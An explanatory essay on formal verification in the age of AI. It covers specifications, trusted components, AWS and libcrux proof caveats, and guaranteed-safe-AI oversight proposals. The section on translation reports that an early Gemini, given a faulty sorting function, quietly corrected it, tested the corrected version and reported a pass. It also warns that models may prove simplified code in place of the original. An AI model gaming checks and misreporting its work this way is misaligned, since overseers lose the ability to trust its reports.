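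The quality of the drafts is another problem. Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, replies to both Kleppmann and de Moura in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*. Almost every AI-written specification he sees contains only obvious properties. The models do badly at subtle properties, which fail because of concurrency, chance or a mistake several steps earlier, and in his view formal methods are most valuable for checking those. Wayne is reporting his own experience, and better models may improve on it. But weak properties are also easier to prove, so rewarding an AI for finished proofs does little to encourage stronger ones. Kleppmann considers the risk of losing subtleties in translation manageable, which seems right when an expert reviews the draft but doubtful when the user cannot read it.

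### Specifying part of a system

Many useful proofs do not need a full account of the system. Memory safety means much the same for every C program, so engineers can prove that a PDF reader never writes outside its own memory without deciding what a PDF is. AI can help with these proofs too. Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar* describes CNnotator, a tool in which a language model drafts a description of how each function in a C program uses memory, and formal methods then check whether the draft is right. The model does not supply the standard for this check, because memory safety is defined independently of it.

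Partial specifications can cover more than memory. Panchekha argues that engineers can often formalize the lower levels of a system even when they cannot formalize its highest goals, such as an attractive design. His example is a University of Washington project to verify the software that controls a neutron therapy machine.

Partial specifications, such as memory safety, could remove a large share of security flaws from software that nobody will ever specify in full. This is the best reply to the title of Dodds's article, and it limits his claim to complete specifications. He would accept most of it, since his own first example of a specification is the one that Rust's borrow checker enforces. Partial specifications would not make the software correct, since two memory-safe PDF readers could still draw different pages from the same file.

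Dodds too places his hope in partial specifications. He points out that a test case is one, because it specifies what the system should do for a single input. Developers willingly write tests because they are immediately useful and take little effort, and he wants specification tools to have the same advantages. He suspects that requiring engineers to start every system from a rigorous specification would mostly fail because it would be too expensive. A small experiment described in Tweag (2026) gives this some support. Tweag's engineer, who has a doctorate in formal proof, found AI's ability to generate proofs very promising but was not convinced that generating code from a tight specification is an efficient way to program.

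Tools for writing difficult specifications hardly exist yet. In 2024 Dodds said there had been more than 50 years of work on tools for things that are easy to specify, and about zero years on tools for things that are hard to specify. Researchers have begun to treat this gap as a subject of its own, and *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, documents a seminar on it. Dodds is encouraged by the example of programming, which is also a way of expressing what people want. Better tools have opened it to hundreds of millions of people.

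The eight-image PDF file that Galois made is a small example of what Dodds has in mind. Now that the abbreviation takes precedence, a correct viewer should show eight identical pictures. Any developer can test a viewer by opening the file, without reading the specification's other 1,000 pages.

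## What a proof leaves out, and how claims about it go too far

Even if the specification is right and an AI has proved that a program meets it, the proof is about a mathematical version of the program, while the user runs machine instructions on a particular computer. Several pieces of software and hardware connect the two. The proof applies to the computer only if these trusted components are correct, and it does not show that they are.

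### From Rust source to a running program

Take a short Rust function that splits a message into blocks, and an engineer who wants to prove in Lean that joining the blocks gives the message back. The engineer first has to get the function into Lean. For safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler rules out memory errors, a tool called Aeneas can translate it. Microsoft uses Aeneas to verify its cryptographic library SymCrypt, according to a talk by the developers of Lean. Even with a finished proof, the engineer is trusting all of the following:

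- The translator. If Aeneas gets a loop slightly wrong, the theorem is about a different loop.
- The model of Rust behind the translation, which determines, for example, what happens when a number gets too big for its type.
- The libraries the function calls. Engineers often write down what a library should do and assume that it does it.
- The compiler, which works from the original Rust and never sees the Lean version.
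- The operating system, which has to stop other programs from changing the function's memory.
- The processor.
- Lean's proof checker, and the software it runs on.

C adds a further difficulty because, according to Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, there are dozens of incompatible formal models of C and related languages. Two proofs about parts of the same program may therefore be impossible to combine.

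The translation is a particular worry when an AI does it. Von Hippel and Dougherty, in *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, warn that a model may find the code too complex, rewrite it more simply and prove the simpler version correct, even though the bugs were in the complex parts it removed. They once gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting function and asked for a test. Gemini corrected the function, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that it passed. A theorem can also establish almost nothing because of how its terms are defined, which was the danger with the unaudited definitions in Dodds's Claude Code experiment. A common precaution is to run the original program and its formal version on the same inputs and compare the results.

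Engineers can remove some links from the chain. AWS has a library of arithmetic routines for cryptography, s2n-bignum, whose proofs apply directly to the bytes of machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler or assembler being correct. They still depend on a model of the processor, which people wrote by hand from the Intel, AMD and Arm manuals. According to *Soundness of s2n-bignum Formal Verification*, the project's own list of its assumptions, every run of the automated tests includes a program that executes random instructions both in the model and on real hardware and compares the results, for 30 minutes on eight cores. Another project that assembles the same source code with its own tools may get different bytes from those the proofs cover, and there is no systematic check for this.

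Von Hippel and Dougherty point out that modelling each extra layer of the machine, such as the compiler or the chip, makes the theorem's statement longer, and someone has to review that statement. So engineers have to stop adding layers at some point.

### Meltdown, Spectre and a model without a clock

A function that checks a password might compare it with the correct one character by character and stop at the first mismatch. An engineer can prove that the function returns "yes" exactly when the two are equal. But an attacker who measures how long the function takes can learn how many characters matched before it stopped, and guess the password one character at a time. The proof is still valid, but it can't rule out timing attacks because its model doesn't include time.

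Meltdown and Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploited processor timing. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it fetched may still be in the cache, a small, fast memory. Reading from the cache takes less time than reading from main memory, so an attacker can time later reads to work out what the processor fetched, and from that infer a password or key. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory in this way.

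Most formal models of a processor execute one instruction after another. They omit both the discarded work and the cache where it leaves traces. A proof that one program cannot read another's memory could therefore be valid in such a model without ruling out either attack. According to *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap*, Dodds used the two attacks in his April 2026 lecture to argue that users need to know exactly what a model assumes.

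Engineers can add some timing to a model. Since late 2025, the s2n-bignum developers have proved that secret data does not affect the sequence of instructions or the memory addresses, and that the code avoids instructions whose duration varies with the data. The password check above would fail this test. The proofs cover every s2n-bignum function that AWS's main cryptographic library uses. But the model still leaves out the processor's guessing, which Spectre-type attacks exploit, and power use, which other attacks measure. Engineers can only model the kinds of attack they know about, and making proofs easier to produce does not help them discover new ones.

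### The bug in Lean's runtime

In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attack on lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that AI had written in Lean and proved correct. The tester had Claude look for flaws over a weekend, after removing the theorems and documentation in case Claude gave up early on code it knew was verified. Claude mostly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

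The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on for things like memory and file access. To make an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. A 64-bit number can't hold a total of 2⁶⁴ or more, so it wraps around to zero. If a program tried to make an array of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime reserved only 23. The program could then read a whole file into that space, overwriting whatever came next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had the bug, and a fix was pending when the post came out.

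The bug was outside Lean's proof-checking kernel, and the post describes no false theorem that Lean accepted. Lean's logic was therefore not the problem, although the kernel also depends on the software underneath it. Later in the year, the developers did fix bugs in the kernel itself, with the July release (Lean, 2026) fixing one that allowed false proofs and a September fix addressing three soundness issues found with AI testing.

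The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, and nobody had proved anything about that part. It did not check the size listed for a file's contents, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

Dodds cited the runtime bug in his lecture that same week. According to the summary, he argued more generally that bugs will cluster just outside the boundary of verification, wherever engineers draw it. Older evidence for this comes from a 2011 study, cited in the post, in which researchers tested the CompCert compiler with random programs and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimizations.

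Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reports something similar about HACL*, a cryptographic library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. It consists of 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C that adapt it to different platforms. Over nine years, most of the bugs users found were in the 1,800 unverified lines. The developers also had to correct the specifications twice. Bhargavan, who helped to build the library, doesn't give the number of bugs, but the unverified part is so small a share of the code that exact counts would hardly matter.

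Some of this clustering is a sign that the proofs worked, since bugs can only remain outside what they cover. But code at the boundary is also unusually exposed. It handles files from strangers and differences between machines, which are hard to specify and therefore likely to be left out of the proof. Attackers can also read the list of what engineers have verified and see what is missing from it.

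### What AWS says about its own proofs

Dodds led the verification of core cryptographic code in AWS LibCrypto. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, a 2021 paper he co-wrote with Boston, Breese and others, describes the first proofs, which cover the encryption routine AES-256-GCM and the hash function SHA-384. The work took about nine person-months and showed that the optimized code, a mixture of C and assembly, gives the same output as a short mathematical specification and makes no memory errors.

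The paper lists what a reader has to trust: the specifications, two functions that allocate and free memory, the verification tool and everything it runs on, the later stages of the compiler, the hardware, and the code's behaviour at input sizes the team did not check. The proofs did not cover timing. The researchers thought a bug in the tool was unlikely to produce a false result by accident. They thought the risk of accidental error was highest in the specifications, so AWS's cryptographers and the verification team both reviewed every line of them.

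AWS publishes a more detailed list next to the proofs. As of May 2024, it defined 25 caveats and showed which applied to each algorithm. Those for AES-256-GCM matter quite a lot. The proof covers only messages whose length is a multiple of 16 bytes, so it doesn't cover encrypting a 1,000-byte message. It also leaves out "additional data", which the routine protects against tampering but doesn't encrypt. TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, supplies additional data with every encrypted record. The proof applies only to certain Intel-type processors, without the newer AVX-512 instructions.

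Where engineers verified neighbouring pieces of code with different tools, the combined result depends on the tools using consistent assumptions about how the language and memory work. For several algorithms, it also depends on the compiler leaving certain functions separate instead of merging them into their callers.

The proofs still have some value despite these gaps. The code that handles a 1,000-byte message is mostly the same code that handles a 992-byte one, and AWS also tests and audits it. But "AWS's encryption is formally verified" is a much bigger claim than anything AWS has proved, and readers can use the list to see how much bigger.

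### The dispute over libcrux

A dispute in February 2026, unrelated to Dodds's own work, shows what can happen when stated guarantees differ from what was actually checked. Cryspen, where Bhargavan is chief research scientist, develops libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library in Rust. On 5 February another company, Symbolic Software, published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries. One was a counter that could wrap around to zero and make the software reuse values that must never repeat, which can expose encrypted messages.

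Bhargavan replied on 12 February that verification had never covered all of libcrux. The guarantees extend only to the verified modules, the library is still in pre-release, and the documentation lists what Cryspen has proved about each part. He discussed two of the bugs, both in unverified code, and wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, though he would be very interested to hear of any. He also said Cryspen was revising its documentation to make it more precise.

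Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* gives three in response. The easiest to follow is in the specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM shortens some numbers to d bits and later expands them again. Expanding a number involves dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number, which is usually done by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder. Cryspen's specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 (rounded down), the divisor in the shortening step. As a result, when d is 1, zero expands to 832 instead of zero.

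The Rust code had the right formula, so a proof that the code matched the specification would have failed and exposed the mistake. But the build system was set to accept this proof without checking it. It also accepted, without checking, a statement in another module that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. Cryspen's status page listed that module as fully verified, but a comment at the top of the file gave it a lower status.

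Bhargavan's claim holds in a narrow sense, because Symbolic Software found that the specifications and a proof were wrong but the code they described was right. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because some of that code was only nominally verified. He also wrote that every change must pass verification again before it goes into the library, but Symbolic Software found no automated run that checked the slower modules. His post could not address these findings because they came in reply to it. Symbolic Software is a harsh critic and a party to the dispute, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

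Both companies would agree that a proof has to be run before anyone relies on it, as AWS runs its proofs after every code change. Whether the proof is run matters more to a customer than whether the repository contains one.

### Proving that a chemistry tool does no harm

All these cases concern well-defined calculations. In his 2024 talk, Dodds also considered an AI tool that designs ways to make chemicals. The specification was that it must not generate chemicals that harm humans. He ranked only general conversational AI as harder to specify.

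Without proving anything about the AI itself, engineers could write a formal model of harmful chemicals, put a guard program between the AI and the user, and prove that the guard rejects everything the model classes as harmful. That proof might be easy if the model were a list of known poisons, because the guard would only have to look up each chemical. The theorem would be true, but the guard would still let through any poison missing from the list.

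A better model would have to predict what a new molecule does in a human body. Because the effect depends on the dose and the person, Dodds thinks this requires a detailed probabilistic model of chemistry and human biology, which nobody has. What counts as harm also depends on law and social convention. Chemotherapy drugs, for example, are poisonous, but doctors give them to patients for good reason. Two harmless products can also be dangerous together, as with household bleach and ammonia, so the model would need a theory of how people might combine and use everything the tool makes.

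Dodds knew of almost no successes with specifications of this kind. This one lacks the clarity and agreement that helped with compilers and cryptography, and most existing tools work with exact logical statements instead of probabilities. Probabilistic programming, which builds uncertainty into programs, might help, but he thought it was at a very early stage. He didn't know how to check such a model against the real world over time, or whether its probabilities would mean anything once someone deliberately looked for the unlikely cases.

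Dodds aimed his remarks partly at guaranteed safe AI, a research programme that David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. It proposes checking an AI's outputs against a safety specification and a formal model of the world before the outputs take effect. Dodds saw a big divide between the programme's plausible applications and "science fiction", and called for experiments.

Defenders of the programme accept that every model is wrong somewhere, but reply that a model only has to err on the safe side. For example, it need not predict a machine's exact temperature if it can guarantee that the temperature stays below 50 degrees. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm, or cover only the short time until the next check. Monitors can compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a safer backup when the two diverge, and AI can help build better models. Defenders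 add that other approaches to AI safety also rely on assumptions about the world, often unwritten ones.

This reply works well for a machine with a thermometer but less well for the chemistry tool. A cautious guard could reject every molecule that chemists have not already shown to be safe, but people want such a tool mainly for new molecules. Monitoring comes too late if the damage takes years to appear. Caution about biology also does not settle what counts as harm.

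Even among supporters of formal methods, few people accept some of the strongest claims made for the field. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, by a proponent of formal methods, calls the idea of writing alignment into a specification and proving an AI "correct" a straw man. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who is not Mike Dodds, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he likes formal verification but thinks many papers on it substantially overclaim.

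Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined the term "scalable formal oversight" for a more modest approach, in which an AI delivers a proof with its work so that people can rely on the proof checker instead of the AI. According to *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, this approach suits AI-written code whose safety requirements people can state formally, such as memory safety or limits on what an agent may access. It would not catch a danger that nobody had specified, and it may be of little use outside programming.
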